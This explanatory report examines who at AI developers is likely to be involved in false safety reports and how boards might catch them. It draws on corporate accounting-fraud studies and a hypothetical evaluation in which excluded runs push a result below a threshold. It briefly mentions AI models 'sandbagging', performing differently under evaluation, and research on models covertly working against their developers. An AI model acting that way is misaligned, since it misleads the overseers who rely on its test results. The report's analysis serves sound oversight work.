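# Senior executives, boards and the misreporting of safety at AI developers

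## What safety-relevant misreporting is, and who handles the information

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build AI systems that write software, carry out long tasks and answer expert questions in biology. Before releasing a new system, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. They report the results to their own boards of directors, in some cases to regulators, and to the public. Outsiders can check little of this because the companies hold the systems, the tests and the records. This raises the questions of who inside a company is most likely to be involved when such a report is false, and whether a board with a different mix of members would prevent or catch false reports more often.

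Most of what the public learns about safety at AI developers comes from two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is a developer's report on a model's test results and safeguards, published with the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The low scores matter more now that lawmakers rely on these documents. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it.

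### What counts as misreporting

Safety-relevant misreporting is a false, misleading or materially incomplete statement about a system's dangers, tests, safeguards or incidents, made to a board, a regulator or the public. Every summary leaves things out, but an omission is material when the missing fact would probably have changed the reader's decision. Misreporting also implies fault, meaning that someone who made or approved the statement knew it was wrong, or could have found out but did not check.

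A safety report can be wrong through honest error, without anyone having lied. Suppose a team tests a model as well as it can and reports that the model cannot do some dangerous task, and six months later outsiders with better tools get the model to do it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff treat any one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep improving the "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. A test can also mislead if the model performs differently under evaluation than in real use. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and lists it among the problems it is still studying. The error is no longer honest once the company learns of it and leaves the old claim standing. For models that fall under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to updating its report if it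 has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds.

Late disclosure means telling people something true after they needed to know it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents together and began rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Assessing any such batch requires knowing when each incident happened and who knew about it. A company that withheld an incident for weeks while it investigated was slow, but if its officers told a regulator during those weeks that nothing had gone wrong, they misreported.

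The hardest boundary to draw is between optimistic and misleading wording. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's claim to have "implemented appropriate information security standards", which gave no detail about the standards, so no reader could show it to be false. Optimism becomes misleading when a careful reader would come away believing something untrue, and one ambiguous term can be enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law sets a lower bar, which includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An officer who assured a regulator that a model posed "no meaningful risk of severe harm" could be right under the first definition but wrong under the second.

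An openly announced change of policy is not misreporting, even when the new policy is weaker. Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic gave its reasons for the change and keeps a public list of versions. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that companies had weakened without clear justification, and in such cases outsiders have trouble telling whether a company is adapting or retreating. A company that changes its policy quietly is misreporting if it goes on citing the old promise.

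### What a board does, and who sits on it

A board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees how the company is run. Directors do not run tests or read logs, so most of what they know about a model's dangers is what the senior officers (the chief executive, the finance chief, the technology chief, the general counsel) tell them. For example, when OpenAI made its safety committee, a group of directors charged with overseeing safety risks, into an independent body, it announced that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The more familiar financial counterpart is an audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the accounts and the outside auditors.

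Directors differ in how close they are to the people who brief them. An inside director is also an executive or employee of the company. He or she may know exactly what a test found, but probably works for the chief executive, unless he or she is the chief executive. An affiliated director, whom some studies call a "gray director", is not on the staff but has business, family or other ties to the company or its managers. One example is a partner in a firm that sells the company computing power. An independent director has no disqualifying tie under the applicable rule, usually a stock exchange's. This legal status does not guarantee distance, because a director can meet the rule and still be an old friend of the chief executive.

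A listed company is a controlled company if one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Several of the board-independence rules do not apply to controlled companies, and the controlling holder can replace any director it finds troublesome.

### One test result, from the evaluation team to the public

A hypothetical company is about to release a new model. Its evaluation team has the model attack a hardened practice network forty times without human help, and the model gets in twelve times, or 30%. The company decided in advance to treat any model with a success rate of 25% or higher as dangerous and to add safeguards before release.

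The route described below for safety information is the one OpenAI set out in April 2025. It may soon be out of date, because OpenAI was preparing another version by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A written procedure is also only evidence of what a company intends to do.

The evaluation team makes its most important choices before it has any results. A model that still refuses dangerous requests, or that has poor tools around it, will fail more often and so look safer. OpenAI therefore aims to test a version that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolding available. After the runs, the testers decide which ones count. Suppose a tester finds that the practice network was misconfigured during four of the twelve successful attacks and throws those four runs out. The result is now 8 out of 36, or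 22%, which puts the model under the threshold. This is an honest correction if the tester checked the failed attacks for the same fault and wrote down the reason, but misreporting if the tester looked for faults only in the successful attacks. Only someone with the logs could tell which it was, meaning colleagues on the team and any outside evaluator whom the company allows to repeat the test. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest marks for allowing such repeats to Anthropic (50%) and OpenAI (25%), and even at those two the company decides whether a repeat happens.

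The safety lead then turns the results into a report. At OpenAI this "Capabilities Report" contains the scores and any observations that should affect how people read them. The caveat that the figure was 30% before the exclusions is the easiest detail to lose at this step. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, who can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study. They weigh all the evidence and are not bound by the score, which is sensible because the tests are imperfect, but also gives them room to reach the conclusion they prefer. The testers would notice a missing caveat if they saw the report. Any OpenAI employee may raise a concern through a formal channel, and may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material. But the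 summary may not show what information the group received.

The information next reaches the senior officers, who have the most freedom. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and makes every final decision on release, with or without the group's advice. Suppose the group in the invented company recommends a delay and the chief executive releases the model anyway. That may be a bad decision, but the chief executive has the authority to make it. Misreporting begins if an officer then tells the board that the advisers were content, or reports "22%, below threshold" and leaves out the argument about the four runs.

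The advisers and testers would be better able to recognize a misreport, but only if they learn what the officer told the board, and the advisers owe their positions to the people they would be contradicting. Companies in other high-risk industries often address this problem with a risk officer in top management, or with internal audit, a unit that checks risk management and reports to the board instead of to management. AI developers' frameworks mostly omit these functions. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies a score of zero for a risk officer and seven a score of zero for internal audit.

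OpenAI's safety committee can demand reports and information from management, and the board can reverse a decision. But directors need a reason to use these powers, and a result reported as "22%, below threshold" gives them none. Directors can also be at fault themselves if they hear of the dispute and do not ask to see the runs. It is also unclear whether every such judgment reaches the board. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee, but it does not specify which ones.

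At Anthropic, safety information also goes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the trustees regularly, and they can request an outside review of its Risk Reports (published assessments of the overall danger from its models) and approve the choice of reviewer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a related rule that the board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on how little its own model adds to existing risk. The trustees' briefings still come from the company, so in the invented case, an outside reviewer with access to the runs would have a much better chance of finding the four missing runs than a trustee at a briefing.

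Last, the company writes the system card. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category of danger and its reasons for release, but it may redact or summarise to protect intellectual property or safety. There are good reasons to redact some details, such as instructions for breaking into a network, but readers can't tell what else has been left out. Anyone who drafts, edits or approves the card can drop the 30% figure, though by then a fair number of staff, and perhaps outside evaluators, may know it. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and scored them all at zero on that point.

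Access for outsiders has since improved, at least at OpenAI. In November 2026 the company announced agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive source code, evaluation data and saved versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Someone with that material could compare the published 22% with the original forty runs. But each firm has its own assignment (Apollo, for example, is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers), and a cyber test that falls outside all four assignments might not be independently checked.

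Information about incidents takes a different route. If the model had escaped the practice network and entered a real company's computers, OpenAI's staff would follow an incident response plan. As OpenAI describes it, they decide whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify, and they later work out whether any law requires a report. An employee can end this process at the start by classing the escape as an ordinary malfunction, without telling anyone outside the company anything false. The engineers who saw the escape would still know about it. The owner of the computers might know too and could come forward, whereas a test score has no victim who could do so.

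### No record of proven cases

No dataset of proven misreporting at AI developers exists, and the closest records cover other things. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) described one of them, the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports. The database covered tangible harms from AI systems already in use, but not near-misses or known vulnerabilities. Kolt and colleagues also noted that no government kept a dedicated database on how companies develop and deploy AI. Even a complete list of incidents would not prove misreporting, because misreporting is a gap between what a company's people knew and what they told others. To prove it in the invented case, an investigator would need both the system card and the logs of the forty runs, which the company holds.

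The lack of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that misreporting is rare. AI companies have been accused of it, but accusations alone don't prove that it happened. Any estimate of who would be involved must be inferred from other evidence. Corporate accounting fraud is the best starting point, because investigators with legal powers have often obtained both the public statement and the private record.

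## Which officers are named in corporate fraud cases

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, named the chief executive, the finance chief or both in more than four out of five cases over false accounts in each of two periods of about a decade. Researchers counted the people named in the SEC's enforcement releases, the documents it publishes to describe such cases. COSO (the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission), which five American accounting and finance associations sponsor, commissioned both studies.

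### Two decades of enforcement releases

Beasley, Carcello and Hermanson (1999), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, identified nearly 300 companies that the SEC had accused of fraud in releases from 1987 to 1997, and closely studied a random sample of about 200. The SEC had named the chief executive in 72% of the sampled cases, the chief financial officer in 43%, and at least one of the two in 83%.

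*Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) covers every fraud case in the SEC's releases from 1998 to 2007 rather than a sample. The researchers read 1,759 releases and kept the cases in which the SEC alleged a breach of either of two anti-fraud rules, which generally require an intent to deceive. That left 347 companies, including Enron and WorldCom, and the releases named individuals at 342 of them. Of those 342 companies, the SEC named the chief executive at 246 (72%), the finance chief at 222 (65%), and at least one of the two at 305 (89%).

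By these figures, the SEC named both officers at 163 companies, or 48%. That is the sum of the counts for each officer (246 + 222) minus the 305 companies where the SEC named at least one, because the sum counts companies with both officers twice. The same calculation for the earlier period (72 + 43 − 83) gives 32%.

| Officers named by the SEC | 1987–1997 | 1998–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Both chief executive and finance chief | 32% | 48% |
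| Chief executive but not finance chief | 40% | 24% |
| Finance chief but not chief executive | 11% | 17% |
| Neither | 17% | 11% |

The total share of cases naming the chief executive did not change, but the releases named the finance chief alongside the chief executive much more often. Finance chiefs may have taken part in more frauds, but part of the rise probably comes from how the researchers counted. In the 1998–2007 study, they counted each person only under his or her highest title, so someone who held both jobs counted only as a chief executive. Such people were probably more common in the earlier sample because its companies were smaller, with median assets of about $16 million, against $93 million in the later one. *COSO's New Fraud Study* (1999), the researchers' summary of their earlier results in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that officers held incompatible jobs, such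 as chief executive and finance chief, at more than 20% of the companies.

For a rough estimate of the counting rule's effect, suppose the earlier study counted titles in the same way, one person held both jobs at a fifth of its companies, and the SEC named that person every time. Excluding those companies leaves 80 of every 100 cases, and the SEC named both officers in 32 of those 80, or 40%. Even on these generous assumptions, the counting rule would explain only about half of the rise from 32% to 48%.

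The SEC also seems to have become readier to name people. It named most other groups more often in the later period, although the share of cases in which it named an outside auditor fell from 29% to 23%. The rise for finance chiefs is therefore weak evidence that they had become less honest. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts personally, can't have had much direct effect on the figures, because only 61 of the 347 companies issued false accounts for periods after 2002. The SEC named both the chief executive and the finance chief in 48% of cases, which is a warning to boards not to count on either one to report the other's dishonesty.

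Top officers often had help. In the 1998–2007 cases, the SEC named the controller, who runs the accounting department, at 34% of the companies, other vice presidents at 38%, and lower-level staff at 23%. It also named outsiders, mostly customers and suppliers, at 24%. It named audit committee members at only seven companies, or 2%. The SEC named other board members in many cases, but the vast majority were also managers of the company.

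Criminal cases were much rarer. Beasley and colleagues searched press reports about 311 of the companies, up to two years after the year of the SEC's last release on each. Prosecutors indicted 64 chief executives (21%) and convicted 41 (13%). They indicted 52 finance chiefs (17%) and convicted 39 (13%). At 311 similar companies with no alleged fraud, prosecutors indicted one chief executive and one finance chief over the same years.

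Those percentages are shares of all 311 companies, including those where the SEC did not name the officer in question. If the SEC named chief executives at 72% of these companies, as it did in the full set, it named about 224 chief executives, and courts convicted about 18% of them. The figure for finance chiefs is about 19%. Both figures are probably too low, since trials can run past the two-year limit and the press often ignores small companies. The SEC's own penalties were more common, and in 47% of the 347 cases the agency barred at least one person from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

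Indicted finance chiefs were convicted more often than indicted chief executives (75% against 64%). The researchers suggest that finance chiefs find it harder to deny knowing about a fraud in the accounts. That is plausible, but with only 116 defendants the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Fraud at every rank

Senior people are a minority of those who commit workplace fraud of all kinds. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Owners and executives committed 16% of the frauds, managers 41%, and employees below them 41%. Frauds by owners and executives caused the largest losses, with a median of $475,000, compared with $125,000 for managers and $50,000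 for other employees. They also went undetected the longest, for a median of 23 months, compared with 14 for managers and 8 for other employees.

These figures seem to clash with the COSO studies until one looks at the kind of fraud. Some 90% of ACFE's cases involved people stealing or misusing their employer's assets, such as a clerk who pays invoices from a company that doesn't exist. Only 6% involved false financial statements, which are much closer to safety-relevant misreporting. (One case can fall under several headings.)

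ACFE also breaks its cases down by department, which allows an estimate of who commits this narrower kind of fraud. About 40 of the 198 cases in executive and upper management (20%) included false financial statements. The accounting department had about 23 such cases (9% of 260), and operations, which had the most frauds overall, had about 8 (3% of 278). The eight departments with the most frauds had roughly 104 such cases in total. Executive and upper management accounts for nearly 40% of these, but for only 13% of the eight departments' frauds of all kinds.

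That is still far below 89%, partly because the two sources count differently. ACFE assigns each case to the department of the main perpetrator, while the COSO studies counted a chief executive or finance chief who appeared anywhere in the releases. If an accountant devised a false entry and the finance chief approved it, ACFE might assign the case to accounting, while the COSO studies would count the finance chief. Such cases are probably common, since more than half of ACFE's cases of false financial statements involved several perpetrators. ACFE also includes cases from charities, government bodies and private firms, not only listed companies.

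ACFE's sample may also miss fraud by senior executives, because examiners usually need someone to hire or assign them, and a dishonest chief executive is well placed to prevent that.

Owners and executives made up 12% of the fraudsters in ACFE's 1996 report and 16% in its 2026 report, while the share of employees below management fell from 58% to 41%. ACFE concludes that fraudsters now hold more senior positions. But for the 1996 report, ACFE used only American cases and required every certified examiner to submit one, so the change may reflect differences in the sample as much as changes in behavior.

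### How the SEC's choices affect the count

The SEC does not have the staff to pursue every fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) reports an average of 54 enforcement releases a year between 2001 and 2014, compared with 220 class actions by investors over securities fraud. Beasley and colleagues acknowledge that the SEC may prefer cases it expects to win, and that it sometimes sweeps through one industry or one type of transaction.

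Investigators may also prefer senior targets because the chief executive and the finance chief sign the annual accounts. Their signatures tie them to the false figure, though investigators must still establish what they knew. To name a sales manager who backdated a contract, investigators must first find the contract. Much the same would happen at the hypothetical AI company whose tester dropped four successful attacks from the results. The people who approved the system card would be easy to identify, but investigators would need the logs to find the tester.

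People named in a release were also not necessarily accused of fraud. The COSO researchers counted everyone the releases named, whether the SEC accused them of fraud or of something less serious, and 322 of the 1,335 releases about the 347 companies contained only non-fraud allegations. The researchers separated the charges for outside auditors and found that the SEC accused 32 of 83 audit firms of breaking the anti-fraud rules and the other 51 of lesser offenses, mostly substandard audits. The 89% figure for top officers includes both kinds of charge, so the share accused of fraud itself may be lower.

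Most of the people named settled without admitting or denying guilt, which proves neither guilt nor innocence. Dyck and colleagues point out that directors' and officers' insurance does not cover executives convicted in court, so even a guilty executive has a strong reason to settle before a verdict.

### Frauds that nobody finds

Every figure so far describes frauds that came to light. To estimate how many stay hidden, Dyck and colleagues studied a group of companies whose frauds were unusually likely to surface. These were the former clients of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. Those companies all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also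 searching them for another fraud like Enron's.

The researchers took frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them, and compared how many surfaced at Andersen's former clients and at other companies. Suppose frauds come to light at 3% of the former clients but at only 1% of the others. If both groups were equally prone to fraud, ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of the frauds at the other companies. It may have caught fewer, because even the new auditors will have missed some. The true rate of fraud can then be worked out as

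true rate = rate of discovered fraud ÷ share of frauds discovered.

The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, some of the extra frauds found among them would be due to that dishonesty rather than better detection, and the estimate of hidden fraud would be too high. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier research that found Andersen's clients corrected past accounts no more often than similar companies did. They also note that Andersen was convicted of obstructing justice, not of bad auditing, and that the conviction was overturned on appeal.

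The estimated share of frauds that are detected depends on the measure: 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, 34% for corrections to past accounts, 47% for securities fraud in general and 52% for cases in enforcement releases. The researchers' best estimate is 33% (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%), based on the auditor and corrected-account measures, for which the comparison has the most statistical power.

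These estimates show how far hidden frauds could change the 89%. At a detection rate of 52%, the 342 cases in which the SEC named individuals would imply about 658 frauds, including 316 that never surfaced. Top officers would have taken part in 46% of all frauds (305 of 658) if they had no part in the hidden ones, and in 94% if they took part in every hidden one. At a detection rate of 33%, the range widens to 29–96%.

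The low end of either range is unlikely because it assumes that senior officers took part in none of the undetected frauds, although they are best able to conceal one. ACFE's figures support this, since frauds by owners and executives went undetected for almost three times as long as those by ordinary employees, though most of those frauds were theft. But the SEC's interest in senior people probably raises the 89% figure. The true share could well be some way below 89% and still be a majority.

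### From fraud cases to officers in general

A top officer is named in 89% of fraud cases. This does not mean that most top officers commit fraud, because the share who do depends on how common fraud is.

Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large listed American companies are committing securities fraud in an average year, including undetected fraud, with a 95% interval from 7% to 14%. Among 1,000 such companies, each with one chief executive and one finance chief, 100 would be committing fraud. If the undetected frauds resemble the ones in the 1998–2007 releases, the frauds at those 100 companies would involve 72 chief executives and 65 finance chiefs, or about 7% of the 2,000 officers.

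Even higher estimates of fraud imply that most top officers are not involved in it. If 14% of companies commit fraud, just under 10% of top officers are involved. Earlier research put the true rate between 10% and 18%, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, and at 18%, about 12% of top officers are involved. Dyck and colleagues also estimate that 41% of companies misrepresent their accounts in an average year, excluding clerical errors. Many of those misstatements may not be deliberate, but if all of them were, and top officers were involved at the same rate as in the SEC's cases, the share of top officers involved would be 28%.

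The calculation is approximate. Dyck and colleagues studied companies with more than $750 million in assets, and at least three quarters of the COSO companies with available accounts were smaller. They also could not establish intent, so their 10% is a rate of alleged fraud. Because the 7% describes a single year, the share of officers who take part in a fraud at some point in their careers must be higher.

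The COSO figures are much more informative once a fraud is known to have happened. Suppose a company in the SEC's files had 300 lower-level employees, and the SEC named two such people whenever it named any. Since it named lower-level employees in 23% of cases, the chance that it named any particular one was about 0.15%, against 72% for the chief executive. Even if the SEC were ten times as likely to name a guilty chief executive as a guilty lower-level employee, the chief executive would still be nearly 50 times as likely as any one lower-level employee to have taken part. A director who learns that a report was false therefore has good reason to ask early what the top officers knew, though without such evidence, the fact that someone is a chief executive gives little reason to suspect fraud.

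Large AI developers are bigger than most of the companies in the COSO studies. At a firm with $93 million in assets, the chief executive may know the main customers and see the monthly sales figures. At a large AI developer, several layers of staff can stand between the chief executive and a test result, so a false result could more easily involve only people below the top executives. Finance chiefs probably appear in so many fraud cases because they are responsible for the figures that turned out to be false. For a false safety report, the closest counterpart is the officer in charge of the safety tests, so investigators would probably need to question that officer rather than the finance chief.

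## How senior officers come to take part in misreporting

The SEC named a top officer in 89% of its fraud cases. When a finance chief, whose job is to keep the accounts accurate, approves false ones, the evidence points to pressure and earlier mistakes at least as strongly as to greed. The chief executive may demand a particular number, colleagues may owe the chief executive their jobs, and officers may start with optimism that they later have to cover up.

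### Pressure on the finance chief

In *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?* (2010), Feng, Ge and colleagues tested whether the reason was greed or pressure. According to the Foster School of Business' *Who Cooks the Books?*, they compared 676 companies that the SEC had accused of manipulating their accounts between 1982 and 2005 with companies it had not accused.

Feng and colleagues found that finance chiefs at companies accused of falsifying accounts did not have significantly more to gain from a rising share price than finance chiefs elsewhere, which suggests that money was not the main reason they took part. Those who did take part also ran a large personal risk, since they incurred heavy legal penalties. The chief executives of the accused companies, however, had significantly more to gain than other chief executives, and more power.

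The accused companies had also changed finance chiefs more often in the three years before the manipulation. Feng and colleagues suggest that some of the departing officers lost their jobs for refusing to take part. If a finance chief refuses a chief executive's order to book next quarter's sale in this quarter, and the chief executive finds a replacement who agrees, only the replacement will appear in an enforcement release. But companies in trouble replace finance chiefs for many reasons, and turnover figures don't show whether an officer was dismissed for honesty or for poor work.

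The SEC sometimes identifies a ringleader in its releases. It charged both the chief executive and the finance chief at 188 companies, and accused 32% of those chief executives and 18% of those finance chiefs of orchestrating the scheme, according to Going Concern's *Pressure from CEOs More Likely to Lead CFO Shenanigans Than Monetary Gain*. These shares total 50%, so in at least half of these cases the SEC accused neither officer of orchestrating the scheme.

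Finance chiefs have a reason to exaggerate the pressure from their chief executives, because blaming them may reduce their own penalty. According to Compliance Week, finance chiefs who had admitted their part in the frauds at WorldCom and HealthSouth testified at the 2005 criminal trials of their chief executives, Bernie Ebbers and Richard Scrushy. They said the chief executives had ordered them to "hit the numbers". Both chief executives denied knowing about the frauds. Juries convicted Ebbers and acquitted Scrushy. Feng and colleagues' comparison of shareholdings is more persuasive than such testimony because it does not depend on what a defendant chose to say.

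Many finance chiefs seem to resist pressure to misreport. CBS News' *CFOs Feel Pressure To Lie* reported a 2002 survey by CFO magazine in which about one in six finance chiefs said a chief executive had pressed them to misrepresent results, and 5% said they had broken accounting rules in the previous five years. Even if everyone who admitted breaking the rules had been pressed, about 70% of those pressed either had not broken the rules or would not admit it. A survey of serving finance chiefs probably also misses some who refused and lost their jobs.

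### A team the chief executive appointed

When a chief executive replaces a reluctant finance chief, the successor owes the chief executive their job. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, studied the effect of such appointments at 2,736 American companies from 1996 to 2006. For each company and year, they calculated the share of the top four executives below the chief executive who were appointed during the chief executive's tenure, and the equivalent share of directors. They related these shares to 309 fraud cases that named the chief executive. They controlled for length of tenure, since a long-serving chief executive will have seen more people appointed.

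*CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)* (Long, 2015) reports that companies where all four executives had arrived under the current chief executive were 20% more likely to have a fraud than companies where none had, and their frauds were 12% less likely to be detected. When the whole board had arrived under the chief executive, fraud was 19% more likely and detection was 14% less likely.

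These two effects almost cancel out in the public record. Among 1,000 companies where none of the four executives arrived during the chief executive's tenure, there might be 100 frauds, a third of which surface, roughly as Dyck and colleagues estimate for large companies. The public would learn of 33 frauds, and 67 would stay hidden. At 1,000 companies where all four arrived during the chief executive's tenure, there would be 120 frauds, of which about 35 would surface and 85 would stay hidden. Because the counts of known frauds would barely differ, Khanna and colleagues used a statistical model (a bivariate probit) that estimates the chance of committing fraud separately from the chance of detection. Nobody observes the hidden frauds, so the estimates depend on assumptions about which features of a company affect one chance and not the other.

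A chief executive who plans to commit fraud might first replace honest colleagues, in which case the plan would explain the appointments. Khanna and colleagues therefore studied the deaths of chief executives, other executives and directors, which create vacancies at times nobody chose. They still found a link between appointments and fraud.

They attribute this to loyalty. A fraud often needs other leaders to help or at least keep quiet, and people tend to feel beholden to whoever hired or promoted them. They also found that chief executives with more appointees around them were less likely to lose their jobs once a fraud came out. A chief executive who knows the team well may also spot a colleague's fraud early, but in these data the harmful effect of closeness was larger. Old ties through schools, employers or clubs made no significant difference to fraud. Among the usual safeguards, only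 an independent audit committee helped to offset the effect of appointments. Long cautions that the large accounting frauds in the period began before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the effect may be different today.

Pay data fit the idea that newly appointed finance chiefs are easier to pressure. Duke Fuqua's *Incumbent CEOs Working With New CFOs Earn 10% More Money* describes a study in which chief executives earned about 10% more, or upwards of $300,000 a year, with a finance chief hired during their tenure than with one they had inherited. They were most likely to earn the extra pay in the finance chief's first three years. The researchers suspect that chief executives press the newcomer to help the company meet its earnings targets, which raises the chief executives' performance pay. But successful chief executives might earn more and have more say in hiring even if they put no pressure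 on the finance chief.

### Optimism that hardens into deception

Many false accounts begin without a plan to deceive anyone. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, read every enforcement release about 49 companies that the SEC pursued between 1996 and 2003. In 13 cases, the SEC gave personal gain as the main motive and made at least one executive hand back money. In the other 36, the main motive was usually to meet a budget or forecast (26 cases) or to raise the share price before seeking new funding (six cases). Schrand and Zechman place Enron, Tyco, Adelphia and HealthSouth in the group of 13, so the most famous scandals are a poor guide to the usual case.

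Suppose a company earns $90 million a year and has promised investors $100 million. In the first year, its officers count $10 million of next year's profit early, because they expect the business to grow. Instead, the company earns $90 million again in the second year. It has already reported $10 million of that, so the officers must borrow $20 million from the third year to reach $100 million. In the third year they must borrow $30 million. The amount they borrow grows each year, even though the business is no worse than it was at the start. The first overstatement may have been an honest misjudgment, but by the second year the officers know they are overstating profit.

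The 36 cases broadly follow this pattern. The median misstatement grew by 18% from the first year to the second and by another 26% from the second to the third, although few cases lasted that long. Schrand and Zechman also checked whether these companies had been unlucky by matching each with a company of similar size in the same industry. Once the misstatements are removed, median profits fell in the first year by 38% at the 36 companies, not much more than the 31% fall at the matched ones. Only the 36 had made the year look better than it was. In the 13 cases of personal gain, the misstatements did not keep growing, and they continued after business had picked up.

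The evidence that overconfident executives caused the early optimism is weaker. The 36 companies were hiring while their results declined, which suggests that their managers believed in a recovery. But the executives did not generally differ from those at the matched companies in education or gender, which the researchers used as rough indicators of overconfidence. In a separate group of 92 software and hardware companies, executives with higher overconfidence scores were more likely to face an SEC case, but only eight of the companies had one.

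Schrand and Zechman found a similar link in a broader sample, where one of their measures was how executives handled their stock options. The idea is that someone who keeps options long after it would pay to cash them in must be very sure that the share price will rise. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina, 2021) compared the standard measure of this kind with detailed personality assessments of chief executives and found that it picks out people of lower ability as well as overconfident ones. Some of the executives who drifted into misreporting may therefore have been bad at forecasting rather than too sure of themselves. The difference matters little for a board, because in both cases an honest mistake is followed by deliberate misstatements.

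### The dispute over share-based pay

Feng and colleagues' result for chief executives supports the common view that pay in shares tempts people to inflate results. *Why Do Corporate Managers Misstate Financial Statements?* by Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson (2007) also supports it, reporting that misstatements were much more likely when the chief executive held a large amount of options that were already worth cashing in. Burns and Kedia (2006) also found that misreporting was linked to the chief executive's options, but not to other kinds of pay. This may be because an option holder gains when the share price rises but, unlike a shareholder, loses nothing more once the option is worthless.

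By contrast, Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2006), whose sample of companies Schrand and Zechman later used, found no consistent link between executives' share-based incentives and fraud. Researchers also disagree about whose pay matters. *CFO promotion based incentives and earnings management* describes the results on chief executives and finance chiefs as mixed, citing both Feng and colleagues and Jiang, Petroni and Wang (2010). Jiang and colleagues found that finance chiefs' share incentives influenced reported earnings more than chief executives' did. They studied the ordinary adjustment of earnings, much of it within the rules, so finance chiefs might adjust figures for their own benefit but commit fraud only under pressure.

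Some of the disagreement may come from grouping different kinds of cases together. In Schrand and Zechman's 36 cases, executives received less performance-based pay than their counterparts at the matched companies, so pay is an unlikely cause. Executives in the 13 cases of personal gain received more fixed pay and more variable pay than those in the 36. A study that pools the two groups could find a strong link, a weak one or none, depending on how many of each it includes. Accounting expertise may also matter, since CPA Practice Advisor describes research in which it raised the risk of a misstatement when executives also had pay incentives.

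Share-based pay is probably a temptation in deliberate fraud but a poor predictor of which companies will misreport. Removing shares from one officer's pay would also do little to reduce pressure from a chief executive who still holds shares.

### How far a head of safety resembles a finance chief

None of these researchers studied AI developers, and apart from testimony about OpenAI there is little direct evidence of how chief executives treat the people who run safety tests. There is some evidence that chief executives influence more than the accounts. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Potsdam, Kutter used enforcement actions by more than 50 American federal agencies to estimate how much individual chief executives affect a company's misconduct. The effect was stronger for non-financial offenses than for financial ones. But dumping waste, for example, is a different act from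 misreporting it, so how well the evidence on finance chiefs applies to the people who run safety tests depends on how similar the two jobs are.

Finance chiefs and safety advisers are most alike in who appoints them. Chief executives usually have a large say in choosing the finance chief, and OpenAI's chief executive controls appointments to its Safety Advisory Group. Those appointments last a year, so an adviser who objects to a release could soon be gone without being dismissed. Terry Shevlin, one of Feng's co-authors, notes that some companies protect the finance chief by having him or her report directly to the audit committee, though he calls this difficult in practice. A finance chief's departure is easier to notice than a head of safety's, because listed American companies must announce it. No such rule covers heads of safety, so outsiders could easily miss the kind of turnover that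 Feng and colleagues found before accounting manipulations.

A finance chief who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison, and that risk gives a reluctant finance chief a good reason to refuse the chief executive. The certification does not cover system cards. A head of safety who never has to certify a system card can more easily let a misleading sentence through, and has a weaker reason to give for refusing.

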